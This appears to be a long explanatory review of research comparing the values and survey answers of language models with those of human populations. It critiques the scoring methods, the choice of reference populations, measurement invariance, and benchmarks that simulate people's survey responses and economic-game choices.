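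Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models cluster outside the range of human diversity. As one piece of evidence, they report that the two most different countries are 0.484 apart and that most models are further than that from even their nearest country. But the average distance between individual people in the same paper is 0.527. The two figures come from slightly different formulas, but they suggest that individuals are often further apart than the most dissimilar countries, so a distance above 0.484 doesn't indicate that a respondent isn't human.

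Distances near 1 are better evidence, but not all models are that far from the overall average. The paper sorts respondents into five clusters, and the centre of the most unusual cluster, which contains 10.5% of respondents, is 0.691 from the average. Six of the 22 models in the main table, including both Claude models, are closer to the average than that.

The evidence for bunching is also mixed. Zhang and colleagues report that 11 of 21 representative models varied less than the most uniform national group, but the other ten did not. The two kinds of variation also aren't equivalent, because a country's comes from differences between people, while a model's comes from the circumstances the researchers wrote into the prompts.

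### Does the 91.9 percent depend on the scoring?

To find out how models differ from people, Zhang and colleagues split the squared distance between a model and a human group into two parts:

*W*² = ‖*μ*ₘ − *μ*ₕ‖² + *S*.

The first part is the squared distance between the average profiles of the model (*μ*ₘ) and the group (*μ*ₕ). The second, *S*, measures the difference in spread. For a single value, it is (*σ*ₘ − *σ*ₕ)², where *σ* is the standard deviation. The first part made up about 91.9% of the gap. On this reading, models differ from people mainly because their average answers are different, and only slightly because their answers vary less.

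The percentage depends heavily on how the researchers combine items into values. Suppose a model's answers are 0.3 above the human average on each of 25 items and never vary, while people's answers to each item have a standard deviation of 0.3. For each item, the squared distance is 0.09 + 0.09, so the shift in the average accounts for half of it. If the 25 items are averaged into one score, and people's answers to different items are unrelated, the standard deviation of people's scores falls to 0.06. The squared distance becomes 0.09 + 0.0036, and the shift accounts for 96% of it. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between items, the shift still accounts for 88%. Averaging removes most of the human variety and leaves the shift intact, so this kind of scoring would produce a figure of roughly 90% even if the models' lack of variety mattered as much as their shift.

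The gap between a model and people also depends on which items count towards which value. If a model is 0.3 above people on one item and 0.3 below on another, the differences cancel when both items belong to the same value, but add 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 to the sum of squared differences when they belong to different values. A doubtful assignment can therefore shrink or enlarge the gap, but it can't create one if the model and people have the same average answer to every item and are scored the same way.

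Five language models made the assignments by majority vote: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-R1. Four of them also appear in the main table. For the question of how important friends are, all five chose stimulation and conformity, although Schwartz's theory classes concern for people close to you as benevolence. Zhang and colleagues treat unanimity as a sign of high confidence, but models with similar training can easily make the same mistake.

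The human results give further reason for doubt. Under this scoring, power ranks second among the ten values for the world's population, but it usually ranks at or near the bottom on Schwartz's own questionnaires. The paper also describes its largest cluster of people as high in stimulation and self-direction, but its main table lists power, universalism and conformity as that cluster's top three values.

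Some value scores may depend on very few items. In a later experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to change the values of two small models, and every change in the power score in their tables is within 0.005 of a multiple of one sixth. Two questions with four options each would produce this pattern. This is only a hint, because the paper also reports that a prompt raised one model's power score from 0.44 to 0.85, which doesn't fit the pattern. If the power score does depend on two items in the main comparison, one wrongly assigned item would corrupt half of it.

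The paper prints different scoring formulas for people and models. A person's score for a value is the average of their answers to its items, while a model's is a sum in which some items count negatively. Unless reversed items were scored the same way for both, some of the shift could be an artefact of the scoring.

Models' average answers probably differ from people's, since Pourdavood found the same for Claude without assigning items to Schwartz's values. The 91.9% figure and the ranking of values are much less certain. Researchers could test both by assigning items to values at random many times, or by giving the models Schwartz's own portraits.

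An outside comparison only partly supports the ranking. A researcher interviewed in Smith School of Business' *the culture clash with AI bots* said that, as of February 2025, Claude, Mistral and DeepSeek stressed following rules, while other chatbots leaned towards self-direction. Conformity is among the top three values of both Claude models in the table, but Zhang and colleagues' top three for DeepSeek are stimulation, self-direction and achievement. The versions differ, so the models may have changed.

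### The language of the question

Most of these experiments used English prompts, but *LLMs and Cultural Values* tested ten models in 11 languages, with native speakers correcting the translations. Its 63 items came from the World Values Survey and the Values Survey Module, a questionnaire that the social psychologist Geert Hofstede developed to compare national cultures. Repeating the items with several wordings and settings produced 332,640 answers.

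Changing the language of the questions changed the models' answers and moved them somewhat towards the values of the corresponding country. But in every language the models remained closest to the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. Telling a model in English to answer from a particular country's perspective worked better than translating the question, and doing both worked no better than the English instruction alone. Older experiments that the paper reviews, on models from 2024 and before, mostly found that answers varied with language but did not come much closer to those of the language's speakers.

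One reason may be that the language of a question doesn't reliably indicate a country. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026), a test of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models, pairs seven languages with 13 countries. It uses Arabic questions for Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, and English ones for Great Britain, Kenya and the United States. Even a model that adapted perfectly to the language of the question could not match both Kenya and Great Britain where their answers differ.

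The ten models in *LLMs and Cultural Values* gave very similar answers, whatever country their developers came from. They were fairly neutral on most topics and progressive on a few, such as social tolerance. Pourdavood's results were more strongly progressive, but his test concentrated on divisive subjects, where a progressive stance shows most. Neutral answers also bring models closer to countries whose averages are near the middle of the scale, which may help explain why Japan appears next to the Netherlands.

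Language had even more influence in a Russian study, where it affected the answers more than the choice of model did, according to Герцен's news report *Российские ученые изучили культурный код ИИ*. The report also says that models take on the values of the people who train them, especially during post-training, and that the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT reproduce the Russian context more accurately. However, a model can know the local context without sharing local values.

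### Whether Claude's constitution explains its answers

Anthropic trains Claude with a constitution, a written set of principles. In the original method, the model criticises and revises its own answers using these principles, and its judgements replace human ratings of harmful replies. *Living constitutions* (2026) describes the first substantive version, from 2023, as a list of short rules for choosing between replies. Anthropic took them from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and the rules for DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow.

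Pourdavood argues that such rules push a model's answers to the ends of a scale. A model that learns to consistently choose the least discriminatory reply will pick the most tolerant option on every question about neighbours. Human raters, by contrast, would pull a model's answers towards their average preference. The argument fits Claude's answers well, but the experiment doesn't test it.

When Pourdavood removed the system prompt and sent only the survey question, Claude's refusal rate rose from 14.9% to 44.4%. On the 33 items that Claude answered in both conditions, its answers were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.98, so the survey instruction did not produce the liberal answers. This comparison can't test the constitution's effect, because Claude had been through the same training in both conditions. In a second experiment, Pourdavood gave the questions to a smaller model, Claude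 Haiku 4.5, and its answers correlated with Sonnet's at 0.96. But the two models have the same developer and probably much of the same training text, so the constitution is only one possible explanation for the similarity.

Comparing Claude with other developers' models is a better check. Tao and colleagues found GPT models near the same countries as Claude, and Atari and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, placed GPT among Western populations. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, both Claude models are closer to the human average than any GPT model, with distances of 0.61 and 0.64 against 0.95 to 1.14. If a constitution made answers more extreme than human ratings do, the GPT models should be closer. The doubts about the scoring apply here too, and the Claude versions are newer than Pourdavood's, but this result does not support his explanation.

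A proper test would compare two models that differ only in their constitutions. The closest is a 2024 experiment that Pourdavood describes. Huang and colleagues collected principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. This model showed less bias on several measures than a model trained on the constitution that Anthropic's researchers wrote. The wording of a constitution can therefore change a model's behaviour, but bias tests are not value surveys, and no one outside the United States took part.

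The constitution has also changed since Claude Sonnet 4. *Living constitutions* describes the current text as a set of broad values, with arguments for them and few rigid rules. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sums up the company's aim as a model that is exceptionally helpful and also honest, thoughtful and caring. Pourdavood's argument about "most" and "least" rules applies much less clearly to this kind of document, and the survey results for Claude Sonnet 4 can't show what effect the current text has.

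### Training text, raters and developers

Models from different companies and countries give similar answers, which suggests a common cause, most obviously their training text. Researchers generally assume that the best-known models learn mostly from English text, but developers disclose too little to confirm this. English text contains a wide range of opinions, so its predominance doesn't by itself explain why a finished model's answers would fall at the liberal end.

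The most direct evidence on post-training comes from Zhang and colleagues' appendix, which allows a before-and-after comparison for 24 pairs of Qwen and Llama models with up to 14 billion parameters. Post-training moved 13 of them further from the human average and 11 closer to it. Some of the changes were large. Llama 3.1 8B's distance from the human average rose from 1.7 to 7.7, while Qwen3 4B's fell from 6.4 to 0.9. These distances come from a two-dimensional plot that compresses the ten values and can distort long distances, so they aren't comparable with those in the table. Even so, they show that post-training doesn't always move models away from people, and its effect seems to depend on what each developer does.

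Zhang and colleagues give conflicting explanations for the bunching. In the introduction, they call it a direct result of alignment practices that deliberately constrain models, but in the discussion they say it is not deliberate and attribute it to how large models compress their training data.

The influence of human raters is the hardest to isolate, because raters follow the developers' instructions. OpinionQA suggests that raters matter, since models trained on human ratings did worst. The developers' nationality is a poor predictor, at least for Claude, whose answers are closer to those of 13 other countries than to the American average. That doesn't rule out an American influence. OpinionQA found that models' opinions lean towards those of liberal, college-educated Americans, and the people who write a company's guidelines may well resemble that group more than Americans as a whole.

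On present evidence, the most likely explanation is that shared training text gives models a common starting point and each developer's post-training then moves them by different amounts. To separate the raters' influence from the developers', researchers would need models that start from the same text and differ only in their raters or only in their developers.

### Survey answers and conduct

Models often avoid committing to an answer unless they are told to complete a survey. Without that instruction, Claude refused 22 of Pourdavood's 55 items in all five runs, mostly items about religion and attitudes to various groups as neighbours. Claude gave liberal answers on these subjects only when instructed to complete the survey, so a user who simply asked the questions would have received no answer.

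Pourdavood also rewrote each item as a request for advice. The question about homosexuality became a message from a parent whose 19-year-old son had just come out, with relatives who wanted the parent to condemn it. Claude Sonnet 4 then used a coding scheme to classify its own replies by the position each implied and how it was presented. In 61% of replies, Claude set out several views and leaned towards one. In 30% it gave a clear recommendation, and in only 3.5% it left the matter to the user's own values or culture. Clear recommendations made up 80% of replies on gender and family, but 13% on moral questions such as abortion and euthanasia. Claude's survey answers are at the end of the scale on both subjects, so they don't show how strongly it will push its view when somebody asks for help.

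Adding a sentence saying which of 12 countries the user was writing from made almost no difference to the position Claude took. In the 545 comparisons with available national data, the coded position changed 138 times, and 83 of those changes were towards the country's average. Each request ran only once per country, so some changes may be due to chance. Claude also coded its own replies, although a human who checked 40 of them differed from it by only 0.175 scale points on average.

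Questionnaires also leave out much of what matters in an assistant's work. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues identified 3,307 values that Claude 3 and 3.5 stated or demonstrated in hundreds of thousands of real conversations. Anthropic later grouped such values by which ones tend to occur together, and found, for example, that replies it classed as warm were often also encouraging and positive. The World Values Survey has no item on whether a respondent encourages people too readily, because its designers wanted to compare societies. But somebody who shows a chatbot a business plan may care more about whether it encourages people too readily than about its position on the cultural map.

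## Which people a model is compared with

Readers can check a claim that a language model answers "like a human" only if they know which people it is compared with. These people are the reference population, and the same answers can look ordinary or extreme depending on who they are. For example, the national averages that Pourdavood used on whether homosexuality is justifiable cover most of the ten-point scale, so almost any answer a model could give is typical of some country.

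### A model as one more country

In *Which Humans?* (2023), Atari, Xue and colleagues treated one of OpenAI's GPT models as an extra country in the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, alongside 94,278 people from 65 nations. They collected 1,000 answers to each question, to match roughly the number the survey has from a typical country, and kept 262 variables. A cluster analysis, which groups countries with similar answers, placed GPT closest to the United States and Uruguay, and then to a group that includes Canada, Great Britain, Australia and Germany. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the furthest away.

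In their main test, Atari and colleagues correlated each country's average answers with GPT's to measure how closely GPT reproduced that country's pattern of answers. They then compared these correlations with a published index of cultural distance from the United States, available for 49 of the countries. The correlation between the two was −0.70, meaning that GPT's answers tended to resemble people's less in countries culturally more distant from the United States. The researchers call this a bias towards WEIRD (Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic) societies.

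GPT's resemblance to a country correlated even more strongly, at 0.85, with the United Nations' Human Development Index, and just as strongly with income per head. Many rich countries are also culturally close to the United States, so these correlations can't be used to tell whether GPT's answers were Western or typical of rich countries. When the researchers reduced the survey to its main dimensions of variation, GPT was an outlier on the third and fourth, unlike any country.

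They also tested how GPT groups things. Given "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", some people pair hair with beard, because both belong to one category, and others pair hair with shampoo, because one is used on the other. Pairing by category is more common in WEIRD societies. GPT's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. But nearly all the human answers to this task came from visitors to yourmorals.org. The Dutch participants, for example, were people who chose to take a psychology test online, whereas the World Values Survey uses a representative sample of Dutch adults.

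The GPT model is now several generations old. Atari told MacAndrew (2026), in *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?*, that follow-up experiments with newer models and with questions in Spanish gave largely the same result. He advised researchers to be "allergic to the term human" and to name particular populations instead. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) did so, comparing ten Chinese and ten American models with thousands of people from the two countries. The Chinese models still reflected American values.

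### Who in Europe agrees with the models

A national average hides the differences between people in the same country, which Wightman and colleagues set out to measure. They took every question about values or opinions from the eleventh wave of the European Social Survey, except those about one particular country. The resulting 47 questions included the 21 Schwartz portraits and others on subjects such as trust, income inequality, gay rights, gender equality and climate change. Three of the climate questions had three versions each, which were given to different respondents at random. The models answered every version, for a total of 53 items. The researchers weighted the versions so that each set of three counted as one question.

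They used the per-person formula to score every respondent against each of the ten models, then calculated how far each group's average was above or below that model's average for all respondents. The ten models differed in their overall scores but much less in which groups they agreed with, so the figures below are averages over all ten. The last column converts each gap into steps on a question answered from 0 to 10.

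| Groups compared (the first agrees more with the models) | Gap in agreement score | Steps on a 0–10 question |
|---|---|---|
| Swedes and Bulgarians | 0.0896 | 1.0 |
| Protestants and Muslims | 0.051 | 0.6 |
| People most and least comfortable with their household income | 0.0385 | 0.4 |
| Women and men | 0.0095 | 0.1 |

Agreement with the models rose with education, with a noticeable jump between master's degrees and doctorates. It was also higher among people with larger incomes, white-collar jobs and no money troubles in childhood, and lower among the unemployed. Religious people agreed with the models less than non-religious people, and Muslims had the lowest average of any demographic group, 0.035 below the overall average. People who did not feel part of their country's ethnic majority were 0.01 below the overall average.

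People on farms or in the countryside had the highest agreement with the models of any type of home area, 0.0145 above average, which does not fit a picture of models that agree with a metropolitan elite. The youngest and oldest respondents both appear to agree less than others, but this pattern comes from averaging models that differ in which ages they agree with.

The religious gap may depend on the questionnaire. Wightman and colleagues point out that several questions deal with gender equality and same-sex couples, and that most models either decline to answer these or answer in favour of equal rights. Respondents with traditional views would then score lower because of these few topics, and a survey without them might show a smaller gap.

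Sweden might score higher than Bulgaria only because its population has a different mix of education, income and religion. To test this, the researchers used people's characteristics to estimate how likely each respondent was to live in their own country, then divided the respondent's weight by that probability. People whose profile is common in Europe but rare in their own country therefore count for more, which gives all countries roughly the same mix. This reduced the spread between countries by only 1% to 15%, depending on the model, so the mix of people explains little of it. But the adjustment worked least well for religious denomination, the characteristic with the widest gap, so religion may explain more of the spread than this result suggests.

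Wightman and colleagues also tried to predict each person's agreement score, and tested the predictions on people left out of the fitting. Country alone explained 7.3% of the variation for Mistral Large, 27.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and between 15% and 22% for the other eight models. All 15 demographic characteristics together explained about as much or less. Country and demographics combined explained much more than either alone, from 27.8% of the variation for DeepSeek V4 to 42.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. Demographics therefore added more than 20 percentage points to what country explained for Opus 4.7, and somewhere between 6 and 13 for DeepSeek V4.

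Allowing the characteristics to interact improved the predictions only a little. For example, agreement seems to rise with education by a similar amount across Europe.

Even for Opus 4.7, more than half of the variation remained unexplained. People from the same country with the same education, income and religion still differ widely in how far they agree with a model. Bulgaria and Sweden are the two countries furthest apart in average agreement. If scores within each country follow a bell curve, the published figures imply that a randomly chosen Bulgarian still agrees with a typical model more than a randomly chosen Swede does about one time in nine.

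How much country matters also depends on the questions. On the 21 portraits alone, country explained much less of the variation for the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models, both in absolute terms and relative to demographics. Wightman and colleagues suggest that answers to the broader questions reflect a country's political climate and media, which is similar to Schwartz's argument for separating values from attitudes. A benchmark of opinion questions will therefore tend to show larger national differences than one of portraits, even with the same models and respondents.

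### Whether a question means the same thing everywhere

Comparing countries also requires measurement invariance, which means that a questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way in each of them. Researchers usually test for it with a model of how a person's answer arises:

answer = *τ* + *λ* × (strength of the value) + error.

Here the loading *λ* measures how strongly the answer responds to the value, and the intercept *τ* sets the level of the answers. Invariance has three levels. Configural invariance requires the same items to measure the same value in every country, metric invariance also requires equal loadings, and scalar invariance requires equal intercepts too. Celsius and Kelvin thermometers would pass the metric test but not the scalar one, because a rise of five degrees is the same on both but a reading of 20 is a very different temperature on each.

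Suppose people in two countries care equally about security, but the security portrait sounds more flattering in one country's translation, so people there answer half a step higher. A model would then look closer to one country than to the other, even though the two countries' values are the same.

Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008), in *Bringing Values Back In*, ran these tests on the 21 portraits with nearly 40,000 people in 20 countries. They could distinguish only seven values, because people's answers did not separate neighbours on Schwartz's circle, such as power and achievement. The seven passed the metric test but failed the scalar one, so researchers can compare across all 20 countries how values relate to each other or to other attitudes, but not how important each value is. Results were better for smaller sets of countries. After letting the intercepts of five items differ,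 the researchers could compare Denmark and Spain on all seven values, and found that Spaniards attached much more importance to security and Danes more to pleasure.

Wightman and colleagues cite this study as one of their reasons for thinking that the concepts are stable enough across Europe. But their agreement score depends on the level of people's answers, and comparing levels across countries requires scalar invariance. Part of the gap between Swedes and Bulgarians could therefore come from how the portraits work in the two languages. Comparisons between richer and poorer people in the same country are safer, because most of them heard the same words. Researchers can't test single questions, such as the one on trust, for invariance, because the test needs several items that measure the same thing.

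The World Values Survey covers more varied countries and does worse on these tests. Alemán and Woods (2016), in *Value Orientations From the World Values Survey*, examined the two dimensions of the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map and found little evidence that either exists as a consistent set of values. Welzel's later, revised dimensions did somewhat better, but Alemán and Woods judged the value dimensions comparable only among a small number of advanced post-industrial democracies. If they are right, Claude's closeness to Denmark on the map is easier to interpret than its distance from Pakistan.

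Results for other parts of the survey are mixed. *Using Alignment Optimization to Test the Measurement Invariance of Gender Role Attitudes* tested a scale of gender role attitudes in 59 countries. Under the usual method, 27 countries achieved partial scalar invariance, which allows some items to differ, and a more tolerant method raised the number to 35. *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy* examined what people in 60 countries think democracy means. The standard tests did not support accurate comparisons between countries on a scale of liberal ideas, such as free elections, but the more tolerant method did. A scale of authoritarian ideas, such as the belief that military rule can be part of democracy, failed even the configural test.

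Some researchers think these failures matter much less than they seem to. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) argue in *Non-invariance?* that many of them result from arithmetic. In a country that averages 1.12 on a scale from 1 to 10, nearly everybody must answer 1, and the standard deviation can't exceed about 1.0. In a country that averages 5.5, it can be as high as 4.5. Answers that hardly vary can't correlate strongly with anything, so the test may fail even if people in both countries understand the question the same way. Welzel and colleagues add that such failures don't affect a scale's links with other variables.

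Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that statisticians already have methods for handling answers bunched at the end of a scale. They also object that checking a scale by its links with other variables already assumes that its scores are comparable, and they give two examples in which ignoring invariance seriously distorts the conclusions. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023), in *Against the Mainstream*, respond with a mathematical proof that differences between group averages on closed scales cause invariance tests to fail.

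A failed test therefore doesn't show whether the cause is the arithmetic or the meaning of the question. Welzel and colleagues' defence is of limited help for comparisons with models, because it mostly concerns how values relate to other things, whereas a statement that a model is closer to Germany than to Pakistan compares the levels of the values themselves.

### The same game in different societies

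People in different societies can interpret the same game differently. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) reported experiments in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. Until then, nearly all players had been university students. In the ultimatum game, players divided a sum worth one or two days' local wages. The average offer was 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru and 58% among the whale hunters of Lamelara in Indonesia, while averages in industrial societies are typically close to 44%.

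Responders also varied. People in industrial societies refuse offers below 20% about half the time. The Tsimane of Bolivia refused no offers, although nearly half were 30% or less. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea refused offers above 50% almost as often as unfairly low ones. Henrich and colleagues explain that accepting a large gift in these societies makes the receiver subordinate to the giver, who can demand repayment at any time. In Kenya, Orma players recognised the public goods game as a *harambee*, a village collection for a school or a road, and contributed 58% of their money. The Machiguenga, who cooperate little outside the family, contributed 22%.

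Two features of a society's economy, how much people depend on markets and how much they gain from working together, explained 68% of the variation in average ultimatum offers. Sex, age and relative wealth explained none of it. In the European survey, by contrast, personal characteristics mattered about as much as country in explaining opinions, so neither kind of reference population can replace the other.

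Six of the 18 groups that Henrich and colleagues list have average offers in the ultimatum game outside the range that Bin Tareaf's equivalence test allows a model. The Machiguenga are one of these groups, so a model that played exactly as they do would fail the test, even though it played like real people.

Students from different places also differ. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran public goods games with 16 groups of students around the world. In one version, players could pay to reduce other players' earnings. Earlier experiments had suggested that people use this power to punish free riders, which keeps contributions high. But in some groups, players punished the most generous contributors as much as the least generous, and sometimes this removed the benefit of punishment. Herrmann and colleagues found more of this antisocial punishment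 in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law.

*Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment* contrasts undergraduates in Boston, Melbourne, Chengdu and Zurich, whose groups quickly learned to cooperate, with undergraduates in Muscat, Istanbul, Minsk and Athens, many of whom punished generosity. Average contributions ranged from 29% to 90% of the players' chips, as Begley reports in *Human nature the world over not so fast*. A model that contributed 60% would therefore look generous or stingy depending on which group of students it was compared with.

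Unlike either project, the Global Preferences Survey (Falk and colleagues, 2018) sampled whole countries, with about 80,000 people in 76 of them. It measures patience, willingness to take risks, reciprocity, altruism and trust, partly by asking about imaginary sums, such as how much of a windfall the respondent would give to a good cause. Preferences varied more within countries than between them. The survey may be a fairer comparison for a model than a laboratory game played for real money, because neither the model nor the survey's respondents have money at stake.

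Many benchmarks rely instead on convenience samples, groups of people whom researchers could easily reach. Yehudai and colleagues took their human data from published psychological studies. One of their tests is a charity game in which players weigh their own gain against a donation, and its human data come from 46 business students. A correlation of 0.3 between a value and a choice, measured on 46 people, has a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.54. With 1,000 people, the interval would run from 0.24 to 0.36. A larger sample of business students would make the estimate more precise but no more representative of other people.

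### What a benchmark has to state

Researchers should report which country a benchmark's participants come from and how they were recruited. The "Europeans" in Wightman and colleagues' comparison, for example, include Israelis but not prisoners or residents of care homes. They are still a far broader group than a student sample.

The year of the survey matters because opinions change. If a model released in 2026 is more tolerant than people who answered the World Values Survey in 2017, it may also differ from people today, or people may have become more tolerant since then.

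Researchers also have to decide how much weight to give each respondent. Wightman and colleagues used weights that correct for groups who answer surveys less often, but not weights for population size, because they didn't want large countries to dominate. As a result, Italy, with 2,865 respondents, counts 3.4 times as much as Iceland, with 842, although Italy has about 150 times as many people. A model that scores 0.70 with Swedes and 0.61 with Bulgarians would have a combined score of 0.64 if every respondent counted equally, because the survey has more Bulgarians, and 0.67 if the countries were weighted by population, because Sweden has more people.

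Researchers also have to choose whether to compare a model with its users or with citizens in general. A developer who wants to know whether an assistant suits its users needs a sample of them, and none of the samples described here consists of users. If a model moderates posts or sorts job applications, it also affects people who have never used a chatbot, so a sample of citizens is more suitable. Whose values ought to count is a separate question. The European data are only weak evidence of how much this choice matters. People who spend the most time online agreed with the models more than average, but so did those who spend the least.

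Finally, benchmark designers have to decide whether a model should match people's average or their spread, which matters more for some populations than others. When students play public goods games, the most common choice is to give nothing, followed by giving everything, so a model that always contributed half would resemble hardly any of them. The same model would look typical among the Ache of Paraguay or the Tsimane, few of whom went to either extreme.

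## Asking a model to answer as a particular person or group

In silicon sampling, researchers give a model a persona prompt and compare its answers with those of the people it is answering for. *SocioBench* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does this with records from the International Social Survey Programme, which asks people in more than 30 countries about subjects such as religion, work and inequality. It turns a real respondent's recorded details into a persona prompt. One prompt describes a 31-year-old Australian woman who finished high school, has a partner and belongs to no religion. The model gets this description, a survey question and the possible answers, and chooses one as if it were her.

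To simulate a group, researchers can ask the model to answer as each of many members and count the answers, or describe the whole group in one prompt and have the model estimate the percentage who would choose each option. The description can consist of a single Schwartz value, as in Yehudai and colleagues' artificial population.

A model that succeeds at this task has learned something about people. If a devout respondent and a secular one give opposite answers to a question, a model that predicts both correctly also gives opposite answers, which can't both reflect its own tendencies.

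### Predicting a group's answers

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets of opinion surveys, personality questionnaires, moral dilemmas, risky choices and other tasks, with participants from more than 130 countries. They put every question into multiple-choice form and tested how well 45 models predicted the human response distribution. The score uses total variation distance (TV), half the summed gaps between two sets of shares:

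*S* = 100 × (1 − TV(people, model) / TV(people, even split)).

A perfect prediction scores 100, and a model that always predicts an even split scores 0. Suppose 60% of people choose the first of four answers, 20% the second, and 10% each of the others. An even split is 0.35 away from this. A model that predicts 39%, 27%, 17% and 17% is 0.21 away, so it scores 100 × (1 − 0.21/0.35) = 40. Hu and colleagues instead divide by the even split's average distance across the whole dataset, because the formula would divide by zero on any question where people split evenly.

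Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had the best score at publication, 40.8. GPT-4.1 scored 34.6, and ten models scored below zero. Hu and colleagues take 40.8 to mean that the best model's predictions are still closer to an even split than to people's answers, but this doesn't follow from the formula. A model can get a middling score by being too certain as well as by being too uncertain. In the example, a model that predicted 81%, 13%, 3% and 3% would also score 40, even though its predictions would be much closer to people's answers than to an even split.

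Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 67 on the opinion polls in OpinionQA, but only 6 on choices between gambles and −38 on one set of moral dilemmas. These scores measure how well the model predicted people's responses, so they show only that it knew more about people's opinions than about their choices, though Hu and colleagues see them as evidence of a gap between models' values and actions. Across eight models, the scores correlated more strongly with a test of knowledge and reasoning (0.94) than with users' ratings of chatbots (0.71). Letting models reason at length before they answered made little difference.

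Predictions got worse when the prompt described a specific group instead of everyone in the dataset. Scores fell by 9.9 points for groups defined by how religious they were, 5.0 for political groups and 1.2 for men and women. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differ a lot, so the drop is probably smaller on an ordinary questionnaire.

*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested much newer models. Claude Opus 5.5, with a few worked examples in its prompt, predicted the answers to new questions with an average total variation distance of 0.033. This figure can't be compared directly with the 0.21 in the example above, because the questions are different. Groups within a country also often answer much alike, which makes a low distance easier to achieve. On another set of questions, using the national figure for every group gave a distance of 0.056,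 and the paper's simulation of each group reduced this by only about a fifth, to 0.045.

### Predicting one person's answers

The models in SocioBench, most of them from 2024, predicted between 33% and 39% of individual answers correctly, compared with 22% for random guessing. On questions about religion and inequality, they were generally less accurate for African respondents than for those from Europe, North America and Oceania.

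Random guessing is an easy standard to beat. On the question that people answer 60/20/10/10, a random guess is right 25% of the time, but a model that gave everybody the most common answer would be right 60% of the time. A model that reproduced the human distribution exactly, without knowing who would give which answer, would be right only 42% of the time (0.6² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1²). A model can therefore score higher on individual accuracy, as on the per-person agreement score, by ignoring the differences between people. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) used stronger baselines that involve no language model, and found that models did poorly on individuals but reproduced a group's spread of answers reasonably well.

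*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) scored 20 models on both kinds of prediction, using records of economic games and a personality questionnaire. It ranked the models by how often each beat the others. The table gives some of the results. The fourth column compares the standard deviation of the model's predictions with that of people's answers, and the last gives the distance between the two averages in human standard deviations.

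| Model | Rank on individuals | Rank on distributions | Spread relative to people | Error in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 3 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 9 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 | 11 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Centaur-70B | 18 | 2 | 0.93 | 0.38 |

Centaur is a Llama model that researchers fine-tuned on records of psychology experiments. Its responses vary almost as much as people's do, but it is poor at predicting which person will give which response. Claude Opus 5 comes closest to people's average responses, but its responses have only about half the spread. On average across tasks, even the best model for each task was 4.6 times as far from the human distribution as one sample of people would be from another.

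On the benchmark, a respondent's other answers were more useful for prediction than demographic details. The best model given only demographic details predicted 32% of questionnaire answers correctly, and the best given all of the person's other answers predicted 49%.

### Forecasting gifts in the dictator game

Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2024), in *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, tested how well language models predict people's behaviour when real money is at stake. They collected the instructions for 108 dictator game experiments in 12 countries and gave them to GPT-4 one at a time. For each experiment, they asked it to imagine 1,000 people from that country and estimate how many would make each choice. This differs from playing the game, in which the model would decide how much to give. The method works for any model, though these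 results are now out of date.

In the 94 standard games, people gave away 30.6% of the money on average, while GPT-4 predicted 42.4%. It correctly predicted that gifts would cluster at nothing, half and everything, but got the sizes of the clusters wrong. In the experiments that reported full distributions, 35% of people gave nothing and 9% gave everything, while GPT-4 predicted 22% for each.

Six of the other experiments offered only two options, keeping everything or giving everything, and differed in a single verb. When the instructions described the selfish option as stealing, 29% of people gave the money away, compared with 5% when they described the generous option as boosting the other player. GPT-4 correctly predicted the most generosity for "steal", but it predicted that 55% would give the money away in that version and 37% in the "boost" version.

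Capraro and colleagues suggest that post-training may have made GPT-4's predictions of people's behaviour too optimistic, though they could not test this. Memorising published results doesn't seem to have made the predictions more accurate, since the errors were about as large for experiments published before GPT-4's training data ended in 2021 as for later ones.

### Right answers in the wrong combinations

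A simulation can misrepresent how answers to different questions are related, which can mislead anyone who relies on it. Scoring each question separately does not detect these errors. Suppose a survey asks about a tax cut and about higher welfare spending, and half of the respondents support each.

| Opinion | People | Simulated group |
|---|---|---|
| Supports both | 10% | 25% |
| Supports only the tax cut | 40% | 25% |
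| Supports only higher spending | 40% | 25% |
| Supports neither | 10% | 25% |

Both columns add up to 50% support for each policy, but the correlation between the two opinions is −0.6 among people and zero in the simulation. A party relying on the simulation would expect 25% of voters to welcome both policies, when only 10% would.

When researchers ask each question in a separate run, the simulated answers can easily lose the links found between real people's answers, because the model doesn't see what the simulated person has already answered. Only the persona can connect the answers. If it includes the person's party, and party explains why people's answers differ, the link may remain. If it includes only age and sex, the link will probably disappear.

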